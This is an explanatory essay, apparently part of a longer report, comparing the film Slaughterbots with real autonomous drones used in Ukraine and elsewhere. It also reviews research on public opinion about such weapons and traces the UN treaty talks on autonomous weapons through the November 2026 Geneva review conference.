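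The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching the tanks. Like the film's weapon, it was cheap, used ordinary electronics, flew with others and needed no pilot at the end of its flight. But it was targeting an object, not a person, let alone a particular person, and it could not get round a building.

The best-documented civilian deaths so far came from a weapon that failed, which fits the argument about accidents that Russell had tried to get away from. A drone that seeks out propane tanks might also fall outside the ban proposed in the sequel, which covers autonomous weapons that target people, although anyone could foresee that an explosion at a petrol station would kill people. The Red Cross's other proposed rules, on unpredictable weapons and on where and against which targets armies may use the rest, would matter more here.

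Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces, too, were testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. No deaths from those tests were publicly known by late August.

### Faces, swarms and prices

Recognising a particular person's face is the feature of the film's drones with the least evidence of use in war. Russell said in 2019 that colleagues who worked on drones could build one that would enter a building, find an individual and kill them "as a class project". This is a plausible expert opinion about what is feasible, but none of the strikes described above involved a search for a particular face.

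Russell responded to doubts about reliability by arguing that a weapon can be useful even if it makes mistakes that would be unacceptable in a self-driving car. He said that one that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army, and that an attacker who wants better odds can send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. In practice, they would often fail together, because bad light or a mask that defeats one drone's camera will probably defeat the other two.

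Drone swarms are more advanced as entertainment than as weapons. By 2022 companies were routinely putting on displays of more than 3,000 quadcopters in perfect formation. But a display can follow a preset plan, and nobody is trying to shoot the drones down. In a true swarm, the drones coordinate with one another as conditions change. According to TechSpot, Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov wrote in 2025 that a new Russian drone, the MS001, could do this and could also find and strike targets without outside commands, but he was not describing an actual swarm attack.

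The reported combat groups were much smaller than the film's swarms, with ten drones near Chasiv Yar and about six at Zaporizhzhia. It is not clear that either group was a swarm. The Zaporizhzhia drones were radio-silent, which persuaded investigators that they had no operator but also means that they were not coordinating by radio. They may simply have flown the same way at the same time.

Prices have moved toward those in the film. TechSpot gives $249 for the small Nvidia computer that the MS001 uses, and Meduza says that the ones at Zaporizhzhia cost a few hundred dollars. The film's salesman asks $25 million to kill half a city. At $249 each, that would buy about 100,000 computers and leave nothing for the aircraft or explosives. Even if every computer guided a drone that killed someone, the deaths would amount to half of a city of no more than about 200,000 people. Specialised chips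 made in bulk might be much cheaper, but for now the salesman's price looks too low for a large city.

Ordinary parts also make it harder to prevent misuse by having manufacturers check their customers. Nvidia told Gizmodo that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups and cannot track them after sale. The modules are not on sale in Russia, but resellers could have supplied them. Checking orders might still catch someone buying 100,000 at once.

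### Nets, jamming and interceptors

Scharre was right that simple barriers work, at least in some places. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) includes a photograph of a piloted Russian drone caught in a net over a road in Druzhkivka, Ukraine. The net would stop an autonomous drone just as well.

Jamming is a less promising defence for the future. The UN experts found that it neutralised the drones on Haftar's side in Libya because those drones depended on a link that Turkish equipment could disrupt. By January 2026, according to *NYT* reporting carried by Charter 97, Ukrainian units were using drones that resisted jamming and could finish an attack without a human. Armies want autonomy largely because it helps drones withstand jamming, and this weakens one of the defences on Scharre's list.

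Defenders are also automating. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step. The battery could help a great deal against six attackers. Against the 10,000 in the earlier example, a city would need 157 such batteries, all within range, even if every interceptor hit a different drone.

Countermeasures exist, but civilian and military protection can be slow to follow. Switzerland, a rich country that took the threat seriously early, does not yet consider itself adequately protected. Its government had evidence in 2018 that a very small charge could kill. Its procurement office, armasuisse, has since been testing defences to close what it calls a "capability gap" against minidrones, and the purchase of a system is planned for 2027.

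### Is anyone building the weapon in the film?

In 2020 the same forum commenter observed that, three years after the film, nobody seemed to be openly developing such drones, and took this as a sign that they were not so easy to make or not so useful. Somebody replied by pointing to the Kargu, which was a fair example of an autonomous weapon, but the film's drones are far smaller and hunt individuals.

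Taken literally, the observation still seems to hold, since no public programme combines all the features. The Swiss army openly experiments with small explosive drones, but Swissinfo's *Swiss army continues field tests of minidrones* describes people flying them, including 20 recruits trained for trials in autumn 2025. The Russian and Ukrainian drones that choose their own targets lack face recognition, and the Russian ones are not small.

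The absence of announcements is now weak evidence of what armies are doing, because Ukraine's reported test stayed out of the news for two years. If armies have not built the film's weapon, its limited military use is a better explanation than technical difficulty, since most of the separate components now exist. An army at war mainly needs to destroy vehicles, fuel and dug-in soldiers, and a charge just big enough to kill one unprotected person is little help with that. The weapon is best suited to murdering chosen civilians in a city, and a government that wanted it for this purpose would have good reason to keep it secret.

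The Russian ambassador predicted that such weapons would not exist until at least 2042. His prediction still stands if he meant palm-sized drones that recognize a victim's face and kill. But the Ukrainian investigators' findings suggest that he was wrong if he meant any drone that picks its own target, because the Russian army used one less than nine years after his prediction.

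## The films' influence on public debate and the treaty talks

Russell recalled that many of his colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch in *Slaughterbots* was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva, however, dismissed the subject as science fiction. The film clearly got people's attention, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed anyone's opinion of autonomous weapons, and harder still to tell whether it affected what governments were willing to sign.

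### Attention

The film had over 2 million views within weeks. In its November 2021 press release for the sequel, the Future of Life Institute put the total at over 70 million, without saying how it had counted. One person can account for several views, and some views last only a few seconds, so far fewer than 70 million people will have watched to the end. But even a tenth of that number would be an unusually large audience for an argument about arms control.

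Journalists and policy experts also noticed the film. CNN called it "the most nightmarish, dystopian film of 2017". CHAI's *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), a notice from the research centre that Russell directs, mentions coverage in the Guardian and discussion at CNAS, where Scharre worked. Scharre's rebuttal appeared in an engineering magazine, a rare response to an eight-minute film.

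Russell was most pleased by the film's effect on press illustrations of autonomous weapons. He wrote in 2022 that stills from it had gradually begun to replace pictures of Terminators. He gave no count, and he is hardly a neutral observer. If he is right, the film achieved one of his aims, because readers who see a small quadcopter are less likely to think that the diplomats are worried about a self-aware AI like Skynet.

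### Opinion

No published study seems to have tested whether watching either film changes people's minds. The nearest is an experiment that the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and about which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular titles that included several about killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

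Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first, but this was true only of the keenest enthusiasts. Young and Carpenter concluded that most of the opposition came from legitimate fears about the weapons rather than from campaigners' language.

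This helps campaigners answer the charge of scaremongering, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade people with a film. It is also only loosely relevant to *Slaughterbots*, because reminding people of Hollywood films they once saw is a much weaker treatment than showing them a film made to persuade. The researchers could randomize the order of the questions but not people's viewing habits, so the enthusiasts may have differed from other people to begin with.

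A newer experiment, described in *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (posted in July 2026), compared an AI-generated video with a long text, a long text with AI-generated pictures, and a short text. The researchers expected the video to arouse the strongest feelings and shift policy preferences the most. The video did no better than the plain long text and marginally worse than the illustrated one, though all three beat the short text on every measure except attentiveness.

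If that result applies to the film, Russell could have persuaded people just as well with a few vivid pages. But it may not apply to a professional production with actors and a plot. Participants in an experiment also read what the researchers give them, whereas millions of people would not have sought out a long essay on scalable weapons. The film's main advantage over an essay may be that people chose to watch it.

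There is better evidence about what the public thinks than about what shaped its views. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. In January 2026 the respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The last use got the least support in every country, but its average score fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The question described a defence system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, which is much milder than anything in the films.

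Survey respondents who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who consider AI powerful and expect rival states to arm themselves with it may think their own army needs it too. A single survey cannot show that fear causes support, but the finding should worry people who campaign by frightening the public, because a film about a cheap weapon that nobody can stop might well leave some viewers wanting their own side to have it first.

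Russell's choice of argument may matter as much as the medium. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people learned about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People responded to the information about risk in similar ways in all four countries, while the type of enemy had no significant effect. Russell thinks the campaign was wrong to emphasise accidents, but these results suggest that the public may respond to that argument. The experiment did not compare it with his own argument about mass killing.

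### The complaints about fear

Some critics objected to the film's use of fear as well as its call for a ban. Peter Lee, who taught politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, compared it in The Conversation to H. G. Wells's science fiction, which had caused panic in the early 20th century. He thought "over-dramatic films" might well cause panic and distress, and wanted calm discussion of how to make good use of the technology. He also saw no prospect of a ban. At The Hague in 1922–23, governments had refused to outlaw bombing from aircraft because they wanted the military advantage, and he expected them to feel the same about drones.

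Lee added that killers in Rwanda murdered 850,000 people in three months in 1994, mainly with machetes and garden tools. He meant, correctly, that mass murder does not require advanced drones. But the Rwandan genocide required a great many willing killers, and Russell fears a weapon that removes this requirement.

Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, a member of a group that campaigns for the control of armed robots, defended the film in the same article. He suggested seeing it more as a wake-up call than as a realistic portrayal, and expected small arms to remain the main weapons of political violence for some time. His defence is sensible, but he claims less for the film than Russell does at the end of it, where Russell calls it "more than just speculation".

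Thomas Callender's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* (2017) was harsher. Callender, then a defence researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the film "sensationalist" and part of a "multimedia shock campaign" that included a website for the fictional arms company. He thought a ban would restrain only law-abiding countries. He also pointed out that the drones in the film hit exactly the people they were sent to kill, so the villains were the humans who sent them.

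The complaint about the website is partly fair. Russell's colleagues believed the sales pitch was real, which he took as a sign of how far the technology had come by 2017. It is also a sign that the makers had disguised their fiction well. If AI researchers could be fooled, so could anyone who saw a clip without Russell's appearance at the end.

The Institute acknowledged in 2021 that some people had found the first film unrealistic, and replied that armies had since used such weapons. That claim is not certain, and it does not address Callender's criticism. He had agreed from the start that the technology was available, but he objected to frightening people into supporting a law that he thought would not work.

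### Geneva from 2017 to 2019

When Russell showed the film in November 2017, the main governments already disagreed about whether to ban autonomous weapons, settle for a political declaration or do neither. The American and British delegations generally argued that autonomous weapons could protect civilians by identifying targets more accurately. Russell answered that this argument assumes armies will use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more groups use them, more often and for other purposes, civilian deaths could rise even as accuracy improves.

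The talks continued in 2019 with two meetings of the expert group and produced eleven guiding principles. Delegates disagreed about their value. Frank Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, quotes Germany calling the result "an important milestone" and even a "politically binding regulation". Russia held that faithful implementation of existing law was enough, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that the diplomacy was moving "at a snail's pace".

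There was little common ground. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020), Scharre named one point of consensus, that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. He considered this more significant than it sounds, because it means that a weapon that cannot be used without targeting civilians is already illegal. After eight CCW meetings on the subject, a majority of the member states wanted to negotiate a legally binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch, but the consensus rule meant that a majority was not enough.

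### A ban by size

In late 2019 Max Tegmark, the Institute's co-founder, invited a small group to his house in Boston. It included AI researchers and people with military, arms control and diplomatic backgrounds, among them both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Russell, who was there, wrote that the discussion seemed to be getting nowhere until the group began to consider compromises. One was to require autonomous weapons to have a minimum weight and explosive payload, which would rule out small antipersonnel drones.

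They had a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. A Russian engineer had developed a musket ball that blew up inside its victim. Russia's diplomats feared an arms race and called a meeting, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. The ban has held, at least approximately, since then.

A similar rule could stop swarms from becoming weapons of mass destruction while leaving the major powers free to develop autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. It would also allow many of the drones that worry people now. If the group had copied the 400-gram limit, for example, the Kargu-2 would have been legal, since it carries about three pounds of explosive.

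Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing but far from ideal. It would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would keep pressing against the limit as they made lighter weapons, and a black market would probably emerge. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple.

Russell does not name the participants, so his account does not show whether Scharre was at the house. The two men did collaborate that year on *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, a policy roadmap published in October 2019 by experts who disagreed about these weapons. It acknowledges that AI might improve compliance with the laws of war and might also fundamentally change violence in war, and that there was no international consensus on what to do.

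### From the 2021 failure to the General Assembly

The sequel came out just before the CCW's review conference of December 2021, which did not produce the treaty advocated in the film. According to Russell, the United States and Russia had jointly blocked any discussion of a legally binding instrument, with some support from Britain, Israel and Australia. The United States proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead.

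Campaigners then looked for a way round the consensus rule. Common Dreams (2022) reported a Human Rights Watch proposal to negotiate through the UN General Assembly or outside the UN, as states had done for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Russell expected the same move. He noted that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had stalled in a body that required consensus before the General Assembly adopted it in 1996.

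In October 2022, 70 countries told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that they supported "internationally agreed rules and limits" on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject, 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It passed a second, 79/62, a year later by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. Few states openly opposed the resolutions, but neither resolution created any duties. In the first, the Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and in the second it arranged consultations in New York.

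### The night of 20 November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, was the best chance yet to begin treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account. Magnus Løvold clearly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, and some of his details come from delegates talking in the corridors.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on the Monday. Even so, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Among them, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led that push, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

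By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. Someone had suggested "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". The United States and Russia were chipping away at the text, as Løvold puts it, and the majority made one concession after another to keep them on board. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty.

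Russia still refused. Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations, and also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal force undecided.

Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 member states will keep talking until 2028. Any one of them can still veto a binding result. Tegmark, speaking for the Institute, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Foulkes (2026) reported in *Killer robots* that humanitarian groups had warned that military AI was advancing far faster than diplomacy.

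Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A treaty negotiated without Russia and the United States would not bind either, but it might still affect what they do. Wright argued in 2017 that the landmine treaty halved the estimated number of casualties, and that even the United States, which never joined, behaved in some ways as if it had.

### What the film changed in Geneva

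The talks began more than three years before the film appeared. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had published a report on lethal autonomous robots in 2013. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a former UN disarmament chief recalls bringing the report to governments' attention. The Financial Times had backed the ban that AI researchers called for in their 2015 open letter. In 2016 even Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, had called it "fundamentally wrong" to give machines the decision to kill, and the vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Congress much the same in 2017.

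The number of states in favour of a ban rose from 22 at the end of the 2017 meeting to 30 in 2022, by Russell's count, and by November 2026 more than 100 states wanted some kind of new law. But in those nine years the Red Cross also called for a treaty, campaigners kept lobbying, and Russia and Ukraine fought a war in which both used drones heavily. Nobody has shown which of these persuaded any particular government, though the war probably did more than an eight-minute film.

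The texts are a better test of whether diplomats took up Russell's argument. If they had, their drafts would probably address cheap weapons in huge numbers, perhaps by limiting production, stockpiles or size. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty on meaningful human control over the use of force. The drafts of November 2026, as Løvold describes them, were mostly about how to "specify" and "codify" the existing laws of war. None of the wording he reports concerns mass production or the number of weapons one person can launch. The proposal closest to the film's argument, the ban by size, came from a private meeting at Tegmark's house.

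The ban proposed in the sequel would still cover the film's drones. The Red Cross had recommended that rule before the Future of Life Institute adopted it, so in this case the treaty debate shaped the sequel.

Russell wrote in 2022 that policy advocacy, public outreach and small expert meetings had "all yielded little progress so far", and he began trying to persuade the professional societies of computer scientists and engineers to take a position. His film was aimed at people who misunderstood the danger, but the governments that blocked the treaty may have understood it and wanted the weapons anyway.
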